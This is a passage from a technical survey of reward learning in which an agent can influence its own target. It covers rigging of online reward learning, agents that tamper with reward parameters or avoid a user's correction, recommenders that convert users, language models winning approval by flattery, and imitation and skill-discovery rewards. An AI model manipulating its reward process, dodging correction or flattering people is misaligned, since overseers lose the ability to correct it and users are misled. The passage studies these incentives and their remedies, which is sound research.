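When a reward model learns from people or events that the agent can affect, the agent's actions influence what it will later be rewarded for. An agent trained to maximise that later reward can gain by making its goal easier. Drift produced by the reward's own gradient doesn't require this incentive. A meta-gradient, for example, adjusts the reward to suit the agent, but the agent doesn't take that adjustment into account when it acts.

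Suppose the household robot doesn't know whether its owners want clean floors or working clocks, and each success is worth 1. One owner always says floors and the other always says clocks, and the robot adopts the wishes of whichever owner it asks. It succeeds at 90% of sweeps and 20% of repairs, so asking the first owner is worth 0.9 and asking the second is worth 0.2. The robot therefore asks the first owner, but it would ask the second if it were better at repairs than at sweeping.

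### A child asks a parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and illustrated it with a child choosing a career. The child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, while $R_D$ gives 1 for becoming a doctor, because banking yields reward more easily in this example.

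A reward function here scores a complete history $h$, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. A reward-learning process $\rho$ assigns each candidate reward function $R$ a probability given the history, written $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", $R_B$ has probability 1.

The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

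Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about its environment. The history $h$ determines both which reward function applies and how well the agent scores on it, so the agent can raise $V$ by doing better at its goal or by ending up with a reward function that gives higher scores.

If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. The child therefore chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask.

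The child steers toward the goal with more reward, which isn't always the easier one. If $R_D$ gave a reward of 20, the child would ask its father, even though medicine would be as hard as before. An agent steers toward what it can easily achieve only if the candidate rewards are on comparable scales.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Let $e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ be the average reward function that the process yields after history $h$. A process is riggable if the agent can change the expected result by changing its policy. In symbols, there is some partial history $h_m$ and some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

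$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e_\rho(h) \mid h_m\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[e_\rho(h) \mid h_m\big]$$

A process is unriggable if the two sides are equal for every partial history and every pair of policies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e_\rho(h) \mid h_m\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[e_\rho(h) \mid h_m\big]$$

An agent with an unriggable reward-learning process can still learn which goal is right, but it can't expect its actions to shift the answer in a direction it chooses. Honest forecasts have the same property. Someone who gives rain a 50% chance may become more certain after checking the sky, but can't expect beforehand that checking will raise the estimate.

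A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers but doesn't create. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$ that gives probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment $\mu$, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in.

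The same child, following the same rule, can belong to any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| Child's belief | Expected result of asking either parent | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
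| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Banker from the mother, doctor from the father | Riggable |

The process in the middle row is influenceable because of the world in which the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain of $R_B$ while that world is still possible, so $\eta$ must assign $R_B$ to that world. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", then by the same argument $\eta$ must assign $R_D$ to it. No $\eta$ can do both, so in that world the reward function the child learns depends on which parent it asks.

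A learning procedure can look sensible and still be riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the paper, describes an AI system that asks two guards, one truthful and one a liar, what people want. The system will adopt the truthful guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard that is. Suppose it is 98% sure and expects the answer to be "cake", but "death" would be much easier to deliver. The system then gains by asking no more questions, or by forcing the guard to answer "death" before it reaches 99%.

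#### How the properties are related

Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always rich enough. Because the expected reward functions match, both processes have the same best policy.

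The counterpart may contain goals that nobody proposed. For the child who thinks the parents' answers are independent, the construction assigns $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$ to the world where both say "banker", and an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to each world where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", one world of each kind remains possible, and the average of their reward functions is $R_B$.

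Riggable processes have a worse defect, which is that they can lead the agent to give up reward under every candidate goal to secure the goal it prefers. Suppose that the child loses 1 point by asking its mother, whichever career is right. In the riggable case, it still asks her, because $10 - 1 = 9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking its father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both goals, with 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. The child would make the same choice for any penalty below 9.

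The best policy for an unriggable process is never certain to lose reward under all the candidate reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues also proved that every riggable process can be relabelled so that its best policy is certain to do so. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The theorem doesn't imply that the loss occurs with the original rewards.

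### The chess player who prefers to lose

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, however, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins.

The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Against an equally strong opponent, and ignoring draws, an honest agent would expect a reward of about 0.5, while one that swaps and plays to lose would expect nearly 1. The swap doesn't change the average reward function, only which reward function goes with which side.

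Ryan Carey suggested a statistical analogy for the difference in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020). An uninfluenceable process resembles a treatment that has no effect on any individual patient, while an unriggable one resembles a treatment that has no effect on average. The chess swap changes the reward in every game, but the changes cancel out on average.

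The chess process is unriggable, so by the converse theorem it has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best policy, which is to make the swap and lose. A proof that a process is uninfluenceable is therefore reassuring only if people would recognise the environments and goals in the proof.

### What the agents did in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the parent example with Q-learning on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under $R_B$, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 under $R_D$, and every move subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, it gives each reward function a weight of one half.

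A second agent used an uninfluenceable version of the process, in which the right goal is whatever the mother would say. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the values of the best policies, taking the mother's answer as the true standard.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own reward | True value | Value for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
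| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| Four combinations, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother was certain to say "banker", the ordinary agent still walked to her to ask, taking five moves instead of one. Her answer gave the agent no new information, but its reward function would not become $R_B$ until it had asked.

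When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided them. Asking would have limited its reward to at most 1, whereas the money was worth 5 under the untested half-and-half mixture. The agent kept the learned reward from being corrected, so the reward never changed and the snapshot test would show no drift.

When the parents' answers were independent, the agent asked its father because he was closer. Half the time he agreed with the mother, and the agent's true reward averaged 5.2. The other half, it collected the wrong object and got a true reward of $-0.3$, so its overall average was 2.45.

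That last loss depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the researchers had chosen the father, the ordinary agent would have scored 5.2 by the true standard as well. The agent's refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a problem, because both parents would have told it to become a doctor.

### Learning what people would have said

The second agent in the gridworld used a repair that works for any reward-learning process. The designer chooses a fixed default policy $\pi_0$, and the agent pursues the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed $\pi_0$:

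$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho)$$

The actual policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the new process is uninfluenceable. In the experiment, the default was to walk straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare the new process to telling an agent to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can forge a letter, but it would contain no information about what the person would have written.

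The repair requires the agent to predict what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent can learn to do this if feedback depends on stable mechanisms that work the same way in the actual and imagined worlds, but that the predictions can take a lot of computation. They also point out that the agent may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. For example, a robot that scratches an heirloom clock in a way it never would have under the default policy could disregard its owner's complaint.

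An uninfluenceable process also doesn't stop the agent from interfering with people for other reasons. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences sooner. The property prevents the agent from influencing which reward function is chosen, but it doesn't ensure that the function is a good one. In a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a reader objects that a reward fixed in advance as the amount a teacher smiles is also uninfluenceable, even though it encourages the agent to drug the teacher.

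The biggest drawback of an unriggable learning process is that it is less flexible. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an unriggable one needs careful definitions in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Christiano and colleagues, however, found that people need to keep giving feedback as the policy changes, so most joint training with human feedback is likely to be riggable. Whether a policy learns to exploit this depends on how training assigns credit.

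### Scoring with the current reward function

The theory assumes an agent that maximises the reward it ends up with. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative, which they trace to Schmidhuber, in which the agent evaluates its plans with the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ denotes the parameters of the reward function at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state, an ordinary agent choosing an action at time $k$ tries to maximise the first of these sums, and the alternative agent the second:

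$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Changing a later $\Theta_t$ does not directly affect the second sum, but it can affect it indirectly, because a future version of the agent with a different reward function would act differently.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the error, and other squares let the agent change its reward settings directly. An ordinary agent changes the settings so that both objects give reward, then collects both. An agent that scores plans with its current reward, and foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward would stay in force has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, so it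 passes the user in the normal course of its work, is corrected, and gathers diamonds.

These conclusions hold only if the reward parameters affect the world solely through the agent's actions, and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the parameters of later reward functions. Everitt and colleagues cite earlier analyses suggesting that some variants of Sarsa naturally take later changes into account, while Q-learning may ignore them.

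#### What one gradient update can reward

Everitt and colleagues studied agents that learn while deployed and left training in separate phases for later work. The same reasoning can be extended to batch training. In the joint procedure described at the start, an update on one batch moves the policy along $\nabla_\theta J(\theta, \phi_k)$, where $J$ is the expected reward and $\phi_k$ the current reward model. The batch may also affect the next reward model, $\phi_{k+1}$. If training gave the policy credit for this effect, the gradient would contain another term:

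$$\frac{\partial J(\theta, \phi_{k+1})}{\partial \phi_{k+1}}\;\frac{d\phi_{k+1}}{d\theta}$$

The ordinary update leaves it out, because it treats the reward model as a constant, as a semi-gradient does with the critic's target.

Suppose the robot gives up 0.1 in reward to show off a freshly swept floor. Its owner likes the display and gives new labels that raise the reward for a clean floor by 0.5 in the next round. An update on the current batch includes only the lost 0.1, so it makes displays less frequent. If the robot also plans to sweep in the next round, the display would earn it an extra $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ there. An update that included both rounds would therefore have a net gain of 0.35 and encourage displays.

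A similar display for a repaired clock would gain only $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, just enough to offset the display's penalty. So when training does credit a policy for its influence on the reward, that influence tends to favour outcomes the policy already reaches, as joint ascent did in the two-outcome example.

Scoring with the current reward removes this incentive within the batch, but it doesn't stop the influence. If the robot shows off floors for some other reason, the owner's labels will still change, and nothing in the update will discourage the robot from doing it.

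### Longer paths for credit

Several common arrangements can restore the missing term. The reward model may change during a long episode, so that early actions get credit for rewards from the updated model. A developer may refit the reward model on a batch before using it to score that batch. A critic can also carry credit across reward updates if the agent has a lasting effect on the state, for example by charming its owner, and the critic learns that such states lead to higher rewards. Language model training that treats each answer as a separate episode usually has no later state through which the critic could do this.

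Credit can also come from a process outside the policy's own training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a learner changing the distribution of its own inputs, and Casper and colleagues later applied it to reward models. The 2020 paper's example is a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks, which can improve its accuracy by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

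Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if such a change would improve the score, and hidden if the learning algorithm would not find it even with unlimited capacity and experience. Changing the algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive while the score stays the same.

#### Tests for a hidden incentive

One test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gives half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but having cooperated at the previous step adds one point. An agent that always defects gets $-0.5$ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent is supposed to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should defect.

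A policy-gradient learner with a discount of zero almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. The updates gave agents no credit for future rewards, but selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation. When they used a policy-gradient method for the outer loop instead, cooperation appeared only if that loop summed rewards over more than one step.

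A discount of zero wasn't always enough, even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, Q-learning still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its moves, so its estimates confused the effect of the current move with the effect of the previous one.

A supervised test gave a similar result. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but made the other number easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with population-based training often predicted above 0.5, while those trained with ordinary gradient descent did not.

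#### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose readers become more interested in the topics they see and use the service more when they like the top article. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The audience usually narrowed to one type of reader within a few hundred steps. This resembles a target drifting toward what the learner can achieve, since a uniform audience is easier to predict.

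The simulated audience would change somewhat under any algorithm, so the experiment measures only the change that the outer loop added. Population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training among learners with accuracy above 60%, but less among those below that level. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before this kind of selection can exploit the incentive.

As a remedy, the researchers tried rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced unwanted behaviour in the simple tests to nearly the ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population and selection at every step. The remedy did not work well in the recommender simulation.

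Reward-model training could have the same weakness. If a developer trains several policies, each together with its own reward model, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the choice will favour any policy that has caused its reward model to give higher scores. Choosing by an answer key or a fixed set of human judgements would avoid this, as long as the policies can't affect the judges.

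### When people's own preferences change

The agent may also change what people want, so the target can move even when the reward model is accurate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to a person whose reward function can change during an episode. Its results come from theory and small constructed examples.

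In one example, Bob doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points by Bob's standards for showing him the first one, but doing so converts him, and each later one earns 100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person who can move irreversibly from one reward function to another. If the long-run average reward available after the change is greater than the best available without it, a system that maximises reactions as they occur and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause the change. If the change loses $C$ in reward once and then brings in $g$ more per step, the system recovers the loss after $C/g$ steps. This is the same as the parent example, except that the child now persuades its father to recommend banking.

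Judging everything by the person's initial reward function removes the gain from making that person easier to please. This corresponds to scoring a batch with the current reward model. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him that way. Retraining the reward model later may not help, because Bob will ask for more of the same. In another example, Derek wants to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Maximising his initial reward means turning him into a poet and keeping him one, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

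Looking only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence either. Clickbait earns more reward immediately but loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted recommender chooses it, while a far-sighted one may not. Converting Bob is also worthwhile within a single step if he judges the action after it has changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues see a similar structure in standard language-model training, where people judge an answer after reading it. The language model can win approval by flattering the reader or hiding information, even if the reward model trained on that approval stays fixed during the episode.

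Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most principled one allows influence only if every reward function the person might come to hold rates the outcome at least as highly as what would happen if the system did nothing. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.

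## Discriminators trained with the policy: imitation and skill discovery

Some systems train without human feedback. Their reward comes from a classifier, or discriminator, that learns from the policy's behaviour. In imitation learning, the classifier distinguishes the policy's behaviour from an expert's. In skill discovery, it identifies which of several skills an agent is performing. If the household robot starts sweeping more often, an imitation classifier will lower the reward for sweeping, while a skill classifier will tend to raise it.

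### Imitating an expert

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied a learner that has recordings of an expert but no reward, and can't ask the expert for more. Simply copying the expert's action in each recorded state takes a lot of data, because small mistakes lead the learner into states that the recordings don't cover. Their method, GAIL, trains a classifier $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that an action in a given state came from the policy and not from the expert. The policy lowers the same quantity that the classifier raises:

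$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_\pi \log D + \rho_E \log(1-D) \Big) \;-\; \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are how often the policy and the expert take action $a$ in state $s$, and $H$, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how random the policy is. In each round, the algorithm records some of the policy's behaviour, takes one gradient step on the classifier, and takes one policy step with $-\log D$ as the reward.

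The best possible classifier outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi + \rho_E)$, so the reward is

$$-\log D = \log\left(1 + \frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\right)$$

Behaviour that the expert never shows earns nothing. Behaviour that the expert does show earns less as the policy does more of it.

Suppose the robot's owner gives demonstrations in which 90% of episodes end with a working clock and 10% with a clean floor, and the classifier's only input is the outcome. If the robot instead produces a working clock in 10% of episodes and a clean floor in 90%, a clean floor earns 0.11 and a working clock 2.30. Once the robot matches its owner, both earn $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The reward for a working clock has fallen as the robot produced that outcome more often, which is the opposite of drift toward what the policy can achieve.

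Suppose a clumsy robot succeeds at 20% of repairs and 90% of sweeps, and each failure leaves a mess that its owner never leaves. The robot can't match the owner exactly. By the measure that GAIL minimises, it comes closest when it attempts repairs in about 79% of episodes, compared with the owner's 90%. The policy has therefore partly adjusted to the robot's low success rate at repairs. But at that point the reward is still 1.90 for a working clock and only 0.42 for a clean floor, so the robot will attempt more repairs if it gets better at them.

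#### What the demonstrations settle, and what they don't

With a perfect classifier and $\lambda = 0$, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its behaviour and the expert's, which is zero only when the two match. The demonstrations therefore determine where training should end, regardless of what the policy can easily do at the start. But real demonstrations are only a small sample of the expert's behaviour. Ho and Ermon point out that matching the sample exactly would rule out every action that was not recorded, so the method relies on the classifier to generalise.

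The tests covered nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the harder robotics tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset, while direct copying never got above 60%. On one task, Reacher, copying needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to train on the true reward.

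Adversarial training can still fail to settle at the matching point, as in the two-parameter example, where it circled the equilibrium. Refitting the classifier perfectly after every small policy step would prevent this in principle, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex in the policy's frequencies. GAIL takes only one classifier step at a time, using noisy samples, so Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move the policy.

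A classifier that separates the two kinds of behaviour perfectly also gives the policy nothing to learn from, because $D$ is close to 1 for everything the policy does and the reward is close to 0 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried a related method whose classifier judges whole episodes, and found that the classifier easily overfitted and gave a poor training signal. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the method scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert.

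#### A reward that outlasts the contest

When GAIL succeeds, its classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so a copy saved at the end of training is useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues designed their method, AIRL, to leave a usable one behind. Its classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert, and has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad \log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

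The second expression is the policy's reward. It has two terms, of which $f$ is the one worth keeping. The other, $-\log \pi$, gives the policy more reward for actions it seldom takes, adding 0.11 for an action it chooses 90% of the time and 4.6 for one it chooses 1% of the time.

At the optimum, $f$ equals the expert's advantage for each action, which depends on the environment as well as the expert's reward. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that adding such a term to a reward does not change which policies are optimal. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected.

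To test this, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from an Ant that ran normally, then disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy. The learned reward produced a crawling gait that scored 130. The true reward produced 316, and a policy copied from GAIL scored $-59$ and failed to move forward. The learned reward thus preserved a good part of the goal, even for a body that couldn't behave as the expert had. Restricting the reward to states can reduce performance, though. When they used AIRL for plain imitation on the Half-Cheetah running robot, it scored 892 with the restriction and 1,840 without it.

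### Skills without an expert

Skill discovery uses no demonstrations. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) trains an agent to find as many different states as it can reliably reach. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a skill label $z$, which has no meaning at first, and acts on it. A classifier $q(z \mid s)$ then predicts the label from the state where the agent ended up. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) instead applies the classifier to every state the agent visits.

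Both methods aim to increase the mutual information between labels and states, which measures how much the state reveals about the label. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they raise a lower bound:

$$I(Z;S) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the policy's reward, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. The classifier learns to increase $\log q(z \mid s)$ in the states the policy visits, and the policy learns to visit states where this value is already high. Eysenbach and colleagues consider this cooperative training an advantage because it avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial methods. In their experiments, changing the random seed made no noticeable difference to the skills.

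#### A familiar state and a new one

Suppose the robot has two equally likely skills, so $-\log p(z)$ is 0.69. Under skill 2, it goes to a corner it never visits under skill 1. After training on many such visits, the classifier gives skill 2 a probability of 99% there, so the reward is $\ln 0.99 + 0.69 = 0.68$.

While still following skill 2, the robot opens a clock case for the first time. The classifier has no data on open cases and gives each skill 50%, so the reward is $\ln 0.5 + 0.69 = 0$. If the classifier mistakenly gives skill 2 only 10%, the reward is $-1.61$. The update pushes the robot back to its corner, even if skill 2 is the only skill that would ever open a case.

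Repeated visits would remove the penalty. If a classifier counts visits, starting from one imaginary visit under each skill, the reward for an open case is 0.29 after one real visit, 0.59 after eight and 0.68 after 98. But the policy loses reward on all of those visits. With two skills, the reward can never exceed 0.69, and the corner already gives almost that much.

#### Easy results win even with a perfect classifier

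A mutual information reward favors skills that reliably produce distinguishable outcomes. Suppose a robot uses two skills equally often. Skill 1 leaves the room alone, and skill 2 attempts a task but leaves the room unchanged if it fails. If the task is sweeping, which succeeds 90% of the time, the mutual information between skill and outcome is 0.53 nats. If the task is clock repair, which succeeds 20% of the time, it is only 0.07 nats, because most attempts fail and no classifier could then confidently tell which skill the robot had used.

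Gregor and colleagues intended this preference, since they set out to count the states that an agent can reliably reach. The preference disappears if practice raises the success rate of repairs to 90%. The penalty on new states, by contrast, falls on skills that are already reliable, and it makes that practice less likely.

Learning the probabilities of the labels makes the problem worse. Gregor and colleagues' method can sample labels more often if they have earned more reward, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it then trained almost only the skills that were already distinctive. On Half-Cheetah, it soon sampled only a handful of skills. DIAYN keeps the probabilities equal, so weak skills continue to be trained. It also rewards random actions within each skill, which tends to push skills apart because two skills that act randomly must visit well-separated states to remain distinguishable.

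### Paying for disagreement

Gregor and colleagues had themselves noticed the penalty on new states. They also struggled to train the reward and the policy together, because the reward was noisy and kept changing. Their first algorithm worked in small gridworlds but failed with neural networks until they alternated between holding the reward fixed while the policy learned and holding the policy fixed while the reward learned.

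Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, traced the penalty to two kinds of uncertainty that the reward treats alike. A classifier may be unsure because two skills really do visit the same state, which is a failing of the policy. It may also be unsure because it lacks data, which more visits would fix. To tell these apart, they trained several classifiers, $q_1$ to $q_N$, and added a bonus called DISDAIN:

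$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(z \mid s)\Big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H\big[q_i(z \mid s)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures the spread of a probability distribution. If the skills overlap and two classifiers both give each skill 50%, the bonus is zero because their predictions match. If one gives skill 2 a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, their average is also 50%, but the bonus is 0.37. The open clock case then earns 0.37 in total instead of 0. The corner still earns more, at 0.68, so the bonus needs a weight above about 1.9 for the case to earn more than the corner. Strouse and colleagues tuned this weight by experiment.

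The first test was a gridworld of four rooms and 104 states. The agent started in a corner with 20 steps per episode, enough to reach 103 of the states, and had 128 labels to use. The measure of success was the effective number of skills, which is 2 raised to the average reward in bits. Without a bonus, agents never exceeded 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN they learned about three times as many, and the best runs reached about 90. The average for each method includes only the best 10 of 20 runs, so it overstates typical performance.

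In the runs without a bonus, cooperative training raised the reward in the first room and left it low in the rooms the agent hardly visited. The snapshot test would detect this as drift if a designer valued all four rooms equally. Training several classifiers without the bonus helped only a little. A simple bonus for rarely visited states worked about as well as DISDAIN, so the gridworld result is strong evidence for the diagnosis but not for DISDAIN in particular.

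Across 57 Atari games, DISDAIN increased the effective number of skills learned by agents with 64 labels. Random network distillation, a popular exploration bonus, did not help significantly and did harm at higher weights. Strouse and colleagues suggest that this bonus suits tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward in skill discovery keeps changing.

*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) describes the disagreement bonus as consumable, because the first skills to reach a new area use it up and leave little to draw other skills there. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) combines a skill classifier with an imitation classifier trained on real demonstrations, but the underlying problem remains. At the start of training, the policy behaves much the same under every label, so the skill classifier learns nothing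 and its reward doesn't push the policy to diversify. The paper uses the disagreement bonus to break this loop.

### Making skills cover distance

More exploration doesn't help if skills can earn full reward while barely differing from each other. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that mutual information ignores scale. Two skills that move a robot's arm one centimetre in opposite directions can be as distinguishable as two that move the robot across the room. The objective therefore has many equally good solutions, and training finds the easiest, which are usually simple, static skills.

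Park and colleagues found that a version of DIAYN with continuous labels learned only to hold different postures on Ant. This failure isn't inevitable, since Eysenbach and colleagues had reported jumping and walking in curves with discrete labels. Researchers have often avoided it by showing the classifier only the robot's position on the floor, but a person must then decide in advance which differences matter.

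Park and colleagues replaced the classifier with a learned map $\phi$ from states to points, and the label with a direction $z$. Their method, LSD, gives this reward for each step:

$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^{\top} z \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le \|x - y\| \;\text{ for all } x, y$$

The constraint prevents $\phi$ from stretching small movements into large ones. If the state records position in metres, moving one centimetre can earn at most 0.01, while moving five metres can earn 5. In tests against earlier methods, LSD covered the most ground in five simulated robot environments and earned the highest final rewards on seven later tasks.

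The constraint works as an outside signal because it ties the reward to distances that the policy can't redefine. It also makes the result depend on units. Recording joint angles in degrees instead of radians would raise the maximum reward for bending a joint by a factor of 57.

LSD is still cooperative, since $\phi$ and the policy both increase the same objective. Suppose one skill ends three metres east and one metre north of the start, and the opposite skill ends three metres west and one metre south. The best linear map under the constraint then rewards the first skill 0.95 for each further metre east but only 0.32 for each further metre north. The reward is therefore larger in the direction the policy already travels furthest. LSD prevents the collapse into tiny differences, but its target still depends on what the policy does well.

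Researchers later kept looking for measures other than plain distinguishability. Park and colleagues published a "controllability-aware" method in 2023 and METRA, based on "metric-aware abstraction", in 2024. *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024) cites both.

### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight relabelling also learns from whatever outcomes the policy reaches, but it does not change the definition of success. The policy takes a goal as an input, and a fixed rule gives a reward of 1 when the outcome matches that goal. Suppose the robot tries to repair a clock and only gets the case open. The algorithm stores the episode a second time with "open the case" as its goal, and the same rule now gives a reward of 1.

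If the robot repairs 10 clocks in 1,000 attempts, the original records contain 10 successes and the relabelled records contain 1,000, nearly all for easier results. The training data are therefore weighted heavily toward results the robot can already achieve, and it learns to open cases long before it learns to repair clocks. But when its owner asks for a working clock, an open case earns a reward of 0 throughout training. In skill discovery, by contrast, "skill 2" means whatever the classifier currently associates with it, which can change from repairing clocks to standing in a corner.

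Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm uses a similar idea. It trains a network to infer which actions led to the final observation, and the network can learn this from any episode, even one with random actions. In a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, the agent learned to pass through the narrow doors and could reach about 403 distinguishable states. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that randomness in the environment biases this algorithm's reward, so training can settle on an inferior solution. The paper's remedy is to learn a model of how the environment responds to actions.

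Relabelled data can also preserve habits for a while. Suppose a robot knows two ways to repair a clock. The better method works 20% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the robot uses the worse one in 90% of its attempts. The worse method then accounts for 82% of the episodes that end with a working clock, so a policy that copies those episodes will mostly keep using it. Each round of copying successes from fresh attempts doubles the odds of the better method, which accounts for 64% of attempts after four rounds. The robot can overcome its habit because the goal stays the same, as long as it still sometimes tries the better method.

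## Language models rewarded for their own agreement or confidence

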